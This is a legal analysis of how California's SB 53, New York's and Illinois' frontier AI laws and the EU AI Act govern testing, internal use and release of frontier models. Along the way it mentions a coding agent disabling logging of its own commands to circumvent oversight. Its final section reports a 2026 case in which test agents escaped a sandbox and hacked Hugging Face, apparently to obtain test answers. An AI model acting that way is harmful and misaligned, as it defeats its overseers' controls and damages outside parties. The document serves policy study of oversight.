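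SB 53's ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban but not to the penalty.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer states in its framework that it runs hacking tests only on networks with no route to the internet, it is then legally required to do so, even though SB 53 does not itself require isolated networks.

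If a developer's framework requires tests to run offline and a team connects one to the internet to save time, the developer has broken its framework and risks a penalty, even if nothing goes wrong. If the developer later announces that all its tests followed the framework, it may also have made a false statement. If its sales staff give business customers the same assurance, the FTC could treat that assurance as deceptive.

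The good-faith exemption would then depend on what people inside the company knew. An executive who relied on a recent check of the network could probably use it, but one who had read a report of the open connection could not. The Attorney General would need the company's internal records to tell which was the case. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

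The rule may also discourage candour. A passage on the LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies will find it safest not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. This is a real danger for interviews and blog posts, where companies lose nothing by staying silent. Large developers have less freedom to stay silent because they must publish a framework and, on release, a transparency report. But they can still word these documents vaguely, and a promise to test "in suitably secure conditions" is much harder to break than one about internet access. A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

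### Models that nobody has described or sold

If a developer uses a research agent only in California and has never mentioned it in public, there is no sales material from which an authority could infer a high-risk purpose. US product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and the developer has done neither. The FTC would struggle to show that the developer misled consumers about an agent it never offered them, unless it had made a general claim about "all our models".

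The EU's liability directive goes somewhat further, because it counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The developer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service includes first using it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even without a sale. If staff in Dublin used the agent and it destroyed a private person's photographs, that person might therefore have a claim. Use only in California would support the developer's defence. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose servers the agent damaged would get nothing under it in either case.

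SB 53's false-statement rule can apply to an unreleased model, but only if the developer makes a statement about it. A large developer must do so, at least in general terms, because its published framework has to cover the internal use of its frontier models. A smaller frontier developer does not need a framework, so if it does not release its model and makes no public claims about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General has no statement to challenge.

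## What release requires, and how it reaches back into testing

Few of the rules on marketing and liability apply to a model that its developer has neither sold nor described. Releasing a model adds further duties, mainly to have certain documents ready. Several of these documents describe training and testing from months earlier, so a developer that plans to release a model has to keep the records they need during training.

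### The documents due in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation covers the model's architecture, its training method, the origin of its data, and the computation and energy used in training. A developer can estimate energy use after training, but it may be unable to trace the origin of its data if it kept no record.

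The Code of Practice's Transparency chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), includes a standard form to help signatories write the first two documents, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write either document. To qualify, according to Freshfields, they must publish the model's weights and architecture, let anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and not make money from it. A licence limited to research does not qualify.

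Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The assessment must cover risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it. The Georgetown University research centre CSET calls the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. Providers may show compliance in ways other than following the Code, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out. The European Commission states in the Code that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

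The main document under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the Model Report. In it, the developer describes the model, evaluations and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable. The developer must also name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, if a developer considers a model safe because the model cannot complete a long cyberattack without human help, the developer should state in the report that the conclusion depends on that limit.

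The table lists the main documents and their deadlines. The last two rows apply to developers that have signed the Code.

| Document | Which providers | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except some open-source providers | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Release |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All, except some open-source providers | Those companies | Release; under the Code, answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
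| Copyright policy | All | Nobody automatically | Release |
| Summary of training content | All | The public | Release |
| Safety framework | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |

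A developer does not need the AI Office to approve its Model Report before releasing the model. If the office finds the report inadequate, the Commission can ask for more information, demand access to the model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Transparency reports in the three states

All three state laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

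None of these items concerns testing. A start-up with revenue of $40 million could meet the requirement in half a page by stating that its model came out on 20 September, writes text and code in English and Spanish, is meant for programmers and is not meant for medical advice.

A large frontier developer must add to its report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under its own safety framework, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says the report also summarises the model's capabilities and limitations. The statute reproduced by AGORA does not list such a summary, although a developer would find it hard to summarise a risk assessment without mentioning capabilities.

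The state laws do not prescribe particular tests. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, and its transparency report summarises the assessments carried out under that framework. If the framework requires a short automated test of hacking ability, the developer can report that test. Under the EU Code, the same developer would have to meet an external standard for how well it ran the evaluation.

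These laws define "deploy" more narrowly than ordinary use does. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving twenty paying customers a preview therefore counts as deployment, while giving a security firm access to look for weaknesses falls under the exception. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted access given mainly for research on the model, which would cover a university group studying how it works.

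The laws let developers publish this information in a larger document, such as the system cards many already release with new models. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Illinois also requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format.

The Illinois timetable leaves some doubt about the reporting duty for releases in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives start dates for several duties but none for the transparency report. The Act doesn't set one either, so the report appears to be due from the day the Act takes effect. A large developer could argue that it has nothing to summarise in the report until Illinois requires a framework in 2028. That argument is weak if the developer already has a framework for California, because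 the Illinois definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to set a national standard in practice. A developer can probably write one transparency report for all three states if it follows the Illinois format, but each state can still enforce its own law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* reproduces a clause that makes New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a report that satisfies California does not excuse a defect under New York law.

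### When the lifecycle begins

Under the AI Act's recitals, providers of models with systemic risk should assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. Freshfields reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle starts with the first large training run, so it excludes small experiments to choose an architecture.

A test run midway through training is therefore part of the released model's assessment. The European Commission describes evaluations in the Code as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Measure 1.2 of the Safety and Security chapter divides the work into two levels.

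During training and afterwards, the developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can set these points by date, amount of training computation, stage of development, or when more people or tools get access to the model. The evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full quality standard. If one produces a worrying result, the developer has to look more closely. The law firm Kennedys adds that signatories must also assess the framework at least every 12 months after the model is placed on the market.

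At least once before release, the developer must go through a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. It analyses each risk, partly through model evaluations.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under criteria it has set in advance.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and begins again.

The developer may reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. Every signatory to the Code must consider a list of risks that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

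The Code sets a standard of elicitation for the evaluations in a full assessment. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do when someone tries hard to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 as requiring methods that limit deception by the model and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the expected use. The methods include better prompts, further training, extra tools and more computation for each task. The practices the institute records include flexible limits on text length in hacking tests, and biological and chemical tests that count a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

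This standard affects the test setup long before release. If customers will use a model with a command line, the developer cannot rely on a test in which the model only answered questions. The Safety and Security chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but under it developers should still consider the software and tools people are likely to use with a model.

Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to cover internal use. The developer must describe how the model has been used so far, including in building, overseeing or evaluating other models, and how it expects people to use the model. It must also describe the versions it uses itself and how their risks and safeguards differ from those of the versions on sale. If researchers have spent three months using a helpful-only version that can start training runs, the AI Office should learn of it from the report, but only after those three months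 have passed.

All of this seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. The two can be reconciled if the duty to evaluate is a condition of release. The Act would then not restrict how a developer tests an unreleased model, but the developer could not place it on the market until it had assessed the risks. This reading preserves the exclusion and explains why the recitals call for evaluations "in particular" before a model first enters the market. It is less convincing for the lighter evaluations, because a check missed during training cannot always be made up later.

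### What reopens the assessment after release

A developer rarely leaves a released model alone for long. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its explanation of why the risks are acceptable. The Code gives several examples:

- The model's capabilities or tendencies change because of further training, new tools or more computation per task.
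- People begin to use the model differently or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one.
- Better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

When a developer deliberately makes a material change to a model, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. After an outside event, such as an incident with a competitor's model, it has a reasonable time to do this. It must send the updated report to the AI Office within five working days of finishing it. It must also provide an update every six months for its most capable models on the market unless, for example, nothing has changed or a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

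The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper criticise this arrangement because the company that wants to ship a change also decides whether it requires a new assessment. But the wording gives the AI Office a way to test that judgment, because the Model Report has to name the conditions on which the safety case depends. If one of those conditions fails, the developer can hardly call the change immaterial.

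The state laws require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but they do not define the term. A large developer writes and applies its own criteria for what counts as substantial, which it must explain in its framework. Kwon and Casper list the missing definition among the gaps in the California and New York laws. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a new report after a substantial modification, but they have no framework in which to define one, so a court would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

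The state laws define a frontier model as a network trained with a given amount of computation. A developer that gives the network a web browser without changing its weights has changed the system but arguably not the model. The Code, however, expressly mentions additional tools. The developer could therefore have to give the AI Office a full new assessment and the states nothing, even though the change makes the model more dangerous in all four jurisdictions.

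New York can do somewhat more about vague criteria than California and Illinois can. Those two states require a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the subject. The text published by the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the subject, and a large developer risks a penalty for publishing a noncompliant document. The New York law also has a section on rulemaking authority, which officials might use to define the term. One possible model from product law is the *Blue Guide*'s test for a substantial modification.

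### One model from training to a new tool

The following example shows the order in which these duties apply. An American developer has signed the EU Code and earned $900 million in each preceding year. It already sells older frontier models and has a safety framework. On 1 February 2027 it begins a 120-day training run in Illinois that will use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 10^24 a day. Its staff in California and New York start using the model for coding on 14 June. On 12 July the developer tests whether the model can break into computers without help. It releases the model worldwide on 20 September and gives it control of customers' servers on 7 February 2028.

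Nobody in the EU uses the model before release, and the developer does not contest the presumption of systemic risk. "July test" marks the cells where the hacking test helps to meet the duty.

| Date and event | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027: training begins | Notify the Commission by 15 February; lighter evaluations at trigger points | Nothing to file for this model | Disclosure statement on file | Disclosure statement on file |
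| 14 June 2027: staff begin to use it | Lighter evaluation, if internal use is a trigger point | Review under the framework before extensive use; risk summaries every quarter | Review under the framework before extensive use; risk summaries every quarter | Risk summaries every quarter |
| 12 July 2027: hacking test | Part of the full assessment (July test) | Assessment under the framework (July test) | Assessment under the framework (July test) | No separate duty to test |
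| 20 September 2027: release | Article 53 documents; full assessment complete; Model Report (July test) | Transparency report with summaries (July test) | Transparency report with summaries (July test) | Transparency report with machine-readable summaries (July test) |
| 7 February 2028: control of servers added | If material, new full assessment and updated Model Report before the change (July test, if still valid) | New transparency report if the framework treats the tool as a substantial modification | New transparency report if the framework treats the tool as a substantial modification | New transparency report if the framework treats the tool as a substantial modification; framework and annual audit duties now apply |

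The developer has booked the computing power for the whole run, so its two-week period for notifying the Commission begins on 1 February. Its framework might set a trigger point for the lighter evaluations at every 3 × 10^25 operations. They would then fall on 2 March, 1 April, 1 May and 31 May, all before anyone has used the model for work.

In June, the states ask more of the developer than the EU does. California and New York expect the developer to review its safeguards before it uses the model extensively, and all three states require summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The EU requires no document at that point unless the framework makes internal use a trigger point. But if engineers in Dublin joined the project, the model would probably count as placed on the market under the integration rule on the day they received it, and the Model Report would be due 14 weeks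 before the public release.

The July test serves the most purposes. Its results go into the Model Report and the transparency report for each state. If the developer tests the same version that its staff use, the results also belong in the next quarterly summary. The developer would be wise to follow the Code's elicitation standard, since it is the only detailed one among the four laws and a weaker test would have to be repeated for the AI Office.

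Not every test is relevant to all the laws. A test of how much the model helps a human hacker would count towards the EU assessment, but the states' definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human supervision. That definition also doesn't mention harmful manipulation, which the EU assessment must cover.

A test result can also go out of date before release. If the developer retrains the model in August to improve it at long tasks, the July result may understate the released model's capabilities. The Code allows the developer to reuse the result only if it is still appropriate. The state laws require the developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but do not expressly require it to say whether the tested version matches the released one. A summary that hid an important difference could still violate the ban on misleading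 statements about catastrophic risk.

By February 2028 the developer may benefit from having tested the more powerful in-house version. If the model already controlled servers in the July test, the developer could reuse much of the result in its new EU assessment, though it would still have to consider that strangers will now instruct the model. If the model had no such access in July, the developer must run a new test before it turns the tool on. If the developer decides that the tool is not a material change, the next regular update of the Model Report would normally be due by 20 March 2028, six months after release.

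### Can anyone judge these duties before release?

A sceptic could object that the EU's lifecycle duties bind only developers that eventually release a model, because only they count as providers under the Act. If the developer in the example skips the evaluation on 1 April and abandons the model in August, it never becomes the model's provider and has breached no duty. If it releases the model in September, the skipped evaluation can count against it. Nobody can know in April whether the developer will release the model, so the AI Office cannot treat the omission as a breach at that point.

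Article 2(8) and the exclusion of prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose model support this objection, as does the Commission's handling of older models. Its guidelines, as Freshfields summarises them, do not require providers to retrain models from before August 2025 where they cannot change what they did in the past or no longer have information about the training data, but providers must disclose and justify the gaps. The Commission thereby accepted that some duties about training make no sense once training is over.

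The uncertainty behind this objection is smaller for a commercial model, because a company that spends a large sum on a training run usually plans to sell the result and knows the conditions for doing so before it starts. Ordinary product law is similar. A manufacturer has to control its production and keep a technical file from the beginning, although an authority can object only to goods that reach the market. These duties therefore affect the factory's daily work, even if some of the goods never leave it.

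Some EU duties also have fixed deadlines before release, including the notice to the Commission and, for signatories of the Code, the safety framework. The Code also commits signatories to deciding whether to proceed with a model's development and use, as well as its release. Officials can therefore ask in April why a planned evaluation did not take place. According to Freshfields, the AI Office expects close and informal contact with providers, which would give it a chance to ask. But the Code is voluntary, and breaking a commitment leads to a fine only if the developer has also broken a duty in the Act.

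The objection is strongest when the danger arises before release. A full assessment in September can still protect customers, because the developer can test the finished model and hold it back if the results are bad. But that assessment cannot establish whether the model was safe for staff to use in June or to connect to a network in July. Developers are meant to use the lighter evaluations to check this at the time, but the AI Office can enforce them only after release, which may never happen. If the model broke into someone's server in July, discovering in the autumn that the developer had skipped a check in April would not help the server's owner.

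California's law avoids part of this problem, and New York's will from January 2027, because a large developer must follow its published framework even for a model it never releases. If the developer has committed in its framework to evaluating a frontier model before staff use it extensively, it breaks the law as soon as it allows that use without the evaluation. The state can act immediately if it learns of the breach. However, the developer chooses its own commitments, and if they include no checks during training, the state has nothing to enforce at that stage.

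## Duties for models used only inside the company

Developers often have a more capable model in-house than the one they sell. METR put the average lead at about two months in early 2026, and OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. During that time, almost nobody outside the company can see how the model behaves in real work.

The in-house version also tends to have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Kwon and Casper add two risks from how staff use it. Employees with the right access can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to other company systems, so one person could turn it towards a harmful goal, on purpose or through a badly worded prompt. Developers also let one AI system direct others with little human oversight, and a group of agents may behave in ways that testing a single agent would not reveal.

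Companies have a reason to accept looser safeguards in-house, because they know their users and control the environment. This addresses the danger of misuse by strangers, but it does not help much if someone steals the model or the model gets around its controls. An unreleased model that can automate research is especially valuable to thieves. A company that uses its best model to speed up its research is also partly deciding, out of public view, what it will sell next and how soon.

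### What California requires without a release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model in-house never has to publish one for that model. The definitions reproduced by AGORA do not define "third party". Employees clearly do not count as third parties, but a sister company might, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together but does not otherwise treat them as one person.

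The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Kwon and Casper read the bill as letting officials enforce this only by stopping the developer from deploying the system, which the bill defines as letting it out of the developer's custody. On that reading, a developer with no plans to release a model would lose nothing by refusing.

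SB 53 avoids this problem because its rules on safety frameworks do not depend on deployment. A large developer's framework must apply to its "frontier models", with no exception for unreleased ones. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". A model that nobody is using can therefore pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, for instance because someone could steal it and use it to help build a weapon.

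The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Four of them matter most for in-house models:

- Paragraph 4 covers reviewing risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Paragraph 7 covers protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders.
- Paragraph 9 covers internal governance, meaning the arrangements that ensure staff carry out the framework.
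- Paragraph 10 covers assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Paragraph 4 requires a review but does not require a particular result. A developer could review its safeguards, find them weak and go ahead anyway, unless its own framework forbids this.

Paragraph 7 probably covers models that customers use only through an app as well as secret ones, because the weights of both are unreleased. The developer must then explain how it protects both. Kwon and Casper list protections a valuable internal model might need, such as development networks with no internet connection, limits on who may work with the model, hardware that prevents copying, monitoring of insiders and checks on suppliers. These measures are expensive and slow the work down, and competition gives companies a reason to skip them. The statute doesn't name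 any of them or set a minimum standard.

The danger in paragraph 10 can come from the model itself. For example, a coding agent that turned off logging of its own commands would be circumventing oversight, even if no employee wanted this. The paragraph applies to any internal use, however limited.

Subdivision (d) separately requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

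The words "any assessment" weaken the duty, because a developer that has made no assessment since its last summary has nothing to summarise. Paragraph 10 partly makes up for this by requiring the developer's framework to describe how it will assess internal-use risk. But the developer decides how often to assess that risk, and if its framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could contain little or nothing.

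It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes testing. The definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use separately, so a developer could argue that a hacking test is part of development and that the summaries need not cover the dangers of running it. The framework's paragraphs on dangerous capabilities and safeguards would still apply, because they concern catastrophic risk at any stage.

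The internal-use rules cover only catastrophic risks. Kwon and Casper mention Elon Musk's statement that the AI model Grok would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what users see. Such a system could influence a great many people even if none of them had access to the model. Under SB 53, its developer would not have to report effects on users' moods or opinions, because these fall well short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

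### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's amended law and the Illinois Act copy most of this wording, including the four framework subjects above and the three-month interval. The laws differ mainly in how much detail the state can demand and who controls the timetable. The table compares AGORA's copy of SB 53 with the New York State Senate's copy of the amended law and the Illinois General Assembly's copy of the engrossed bill.

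| Rule on internal use | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" the risk | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the risk | How the developer "approaches" the risk |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
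| Using a schedule other than every three months | The developer gives written notice | The office must agree | The agency must agree |
| Passing summaries to other authorities | No express power | Express power | No express power, though the Attorney General seems to have access |

The Illinois bill kept its internal-use rules through to the signed law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the enrolled bill, the version both chambers passed, and lists internal-use risks among the required contents of the framework. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the regular summaries as part of the signed law.

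A California developer that prefers to report every six months can write to the Office of Emergency Services and start doing so. To challenge this, the state would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable, a term the statute does not define. Officials in New York and Illinois, however, can refuse a proposed schedule. They could also use this power to get better information, for example by accepting a longer interval only if the developer reports whenever it gives staff a new model.

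The rules on passing information to other authorities affect enforcement. In California, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, but the clause on sharing reports mentions only incident reports and employee reports, not the internal-use summaries. An official who read a worrying summary could argue that the Attorney General's staff had a "specific need to know", but the statute does not specify this. New York's law names the summaries and directs the office to consider sending them to the Attorney General.

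New York's law, however, covers only models with some link to the state, a limit that California's definitions don't contain. A public chatbot will nearly always have such a link, because New Yorkers use it. A model that a company trains in Texas and lets only its staff in California use would not, so the developer could leave it out of the New York summaries. Kwon and Casper consider this limit significant.

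### Publishing a framework and following it

All three laws require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. In Illinois, this duty starts in 2028, so during 2027 a large developer must send the agency its summaries but does not yet need a framework under Illinois law.

New York can penalize a developer separately for failing to comply with the framework, failing to publish a compliant document, making false statements or failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature reduced these amounts from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing is unlikely to delay using a model because of the lower penalties, though damage to its reputation might be a stronger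 reason.

Before 2026 these frameworks were voluntary. In the opening section of SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already made them an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law made the practice mandatory and left most of the content to the developers.

Developers have begun to write their frameworks with the state laws in mind. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to align with the requirements of all three states. They call the framework voluntary, but it may be binding in California. If OpenAI relies on it to meet its duty under SB 53, the company must keep the framework's commitments on internal use, and breaking them would violate the statute.

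A developer can still change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version. The laws do not settle which version applies in the meantime. Suppose a framework requires a safety review before more than 100 employees use a new model. The developer could raise the limit to 1,000 on Monday and give the model to 800 employees on Tuesday without a review, while the public version still said 100. It could claim that it was following its current framework. The state could answer that the laws require compliance with a framework the developer has published, so the old limit applies until the new version is online. The state's reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any breach by amending its framework afterwards.

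### When internal use becomes extensive

None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper call this an important gap in the California and New York laws, because a model can pass gradually from experiments to daily work. They say the word could depend on how long or how much staff use the model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, and how much the company relies on its output.

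The choice can move the review date by months. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 40 researchers on 1 March, and they run 5,000 copies at once as research agents. On 1 May the developer gives it to all its engineers and lets it change the code behind the company's products. By 1 September the engineers use it for most of their work and could not meet their deadlines without it.

| What "extensively" depends on | Possible test | Date on which use becomes extensive |
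|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 1,000 copies running at once | 1 March |
| Duration | More than 30 days of use | 31 March |
| Integration | Permission to change live code | 1 May |
| Reliance | Most engineering work depends on the model | 1 September |

Each test is a defensible reading of "extensive", and the developer picks one when it writes its framework. A company that wanted to move quickly would choose the reliance test. By September it might well have already released the model, so the pre-release review would come first and the review before extensive internal use would add nothing.

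The reliance test also fits the statute poorly, because paragraph 4 refers to a "decision" to use a model extensively, and nobody at the company decides on a particular day to become dependent on it. A test based on permissions works better because someone has to decide to grant them. A count of users would be easy to check but would miss the 40 researchers, who may be doing the riskiest work in the company.

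The gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. That threshold appears only in paragraph 4, which requires a review. Even if only 40 people work with a model, its developer has to manage the risks of any internal use under paragraph 10, protect its unreleased weights under paragraph 7 and send summaries under subdivision (d). A developer that sets a very high bar for "extensive" can delay the review, but it still has the other duties.

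That review is still the only point where the state laws expect a developer to consider whether to go ahead with an in-house model. The other duties apply once the model is in use.

New York may be able to demand a clearer answer, because a framework that only repeats the word "extensively" hardly describes the subject "in detail". The state could seek a penalty for the inadequate framework without having to show that the company had used a model too soon.

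### A model that changes between two summaries

The other gap arises because in-house models can change faster than models on sale. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and fits into new workflows throughout February. By March its capabilities may be quite different, even though no single change seemed important.

For example, suppose a large developer in California uses a research agent that it has never released, and sends its summaries on 1 January and 1 April. In a test just before the first summary, the agent completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer then retrains the agent every night on the day's work. Each update raises the agent's success rate by 1% of the current rate, so it goes from 20% to 20.2% after the first night.

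A normal test would not detect an improvement of this size, but the gains compound, and after 90 days the agent would complete about 49 of the 100 tasks. Meanwhile, on 20 January, the developer lets the agent start training runs. On 10 February three teams make their own copies of the agent and begin adapting them. On 15 March one team abandons its copy, which had become the best of the three at breaking into computers.

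The developer's framework requires a new assessment if an update raises the success rate by more than 10%. Whether this ever happens depends on the comparison it specifies:

- If the developer compares each version with the one from the day before, the increase is always 1%. It never has to reassess the agent, even though the success rate has more than doubled.
- If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, the tenth update crosses the line, and it has to repeat the assessment about every ten days.

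The second method detects the drift, but it requires nine assessments in a quarter. If each one took a team of specialists two weeks, the developer could not keep up. It could raise the limit to 50%, which would mean new assessments after 41 and 82 days, or run a short automated test every week and do the full assessment only when a result is surprising. A competent developer would probably do something like this, but the state laws also allow the first method.

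California's law does not require the developer to tell the state about any of these changes before 1 April. The developer's own criteria for a "substantially modified" model only determine when a modified version needs a new transparency report, which is due only on deployment. Subdivision (d) mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but this may mean updates to the reporting schedule.

The April summary would cover any assessments the developer had made. If the developer tested the main version in late March, the state would learn about the higher success rate. The state might learn nothing about the copy that one team abandoned on 15 March, because nobody assessed it. Kwon and Casper conclude that quarterly reports on such systems may be snapshots of "moving targets".

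The reporting interval is even longer relative to the short time that models are used internally before release. If a developer reports every three months and starts using a new model in-house at a random date, two months before releasing it, there is a one-in-three chance that no summary falls due before release. The public would then have the model before the state had received any account of its internal use. With a six-month period like GPT-4's, two summaries would fall due. Even a summary due before release may not mention the new model if the developer has not yet assessed the risks of using it.

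This criticism is partly mistaken, because the main safeguard is the developer's duty to follow its framework, not the summaries. That duty applies every day and covers what the framework says about managing internal risks, so the developer breaks the law on the day it fails to comply. Daily reports would not obviously help, because an office with few AI specialists could not read them. More frequent reporting would also do little if the developer had not tested its model. However, the state gets no report when something important changes, such as the decision on 20 January to let the agent start training runs. The developer took that step deliberately on a known date and could have reported it in a paragraph.

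Kwon and Casper think the trigger points in the EU's Code of Practice deal with continuous change more directly than fixed intervals do, although a provider can still treat each small change as immaterial and never assess the combined effect.

### The case for leaving the wording open

Legislators had some reason not to be more precise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. According to the report, SB 53 responds by relying on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on the findings.

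This argument applies well to "extensively". If the legislature had defined the word in 2025, it might have set a threshold such as 500 employees. A company could now do much of its research with 40 people and several thousand agents without reaching it. With an open term, each developer has to propose a definition that suits its own work, and officials and researchers can compare the definitions because the frameworks are public. If one company requires a review before a model may work on live code and another waits until most of its staff depend on the model, the second will have to explain why it waits.

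One of the authors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. The authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. They also say the state will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which would happen largely in-house.

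The argument is weakest on how lessons from practice would get into the rules. Comparing frameworks shows what companies promise about internal use, but the evidence of what they do is mostly in the confidential summaries, and California's annual public report on incidents does not have to draw on those. The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the department is not instructed to look at "extensively". The Office of Emergency Services has no express power to define that word.

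New York's officials are better placed to learn from experience. Apart from any rules they make, the office that reads the summaries must produce an annual report, starting in January 2028, that includes any changes it recommends to the law. Illinois requires a similar report starting in January 2029. In California, a clearer definition would have to come from a court, a new statute or the developers.

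## When a test causes harm outside the laboratory

Developers send California their summaries of internal risk on a schedule. The state laws and the AI Act also require a report when something goes badly wrong, which can happen during a test. In 2026, hacking tests at two developers ended in break-ins at outside organisations, and lawyers disagreed about whether the developers had to report the break-ins.

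### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test, although no human had told them to. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that the activity inside its own systems lasted roughly two and a half days. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* puts the number of agents at about 700, based on investigations by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

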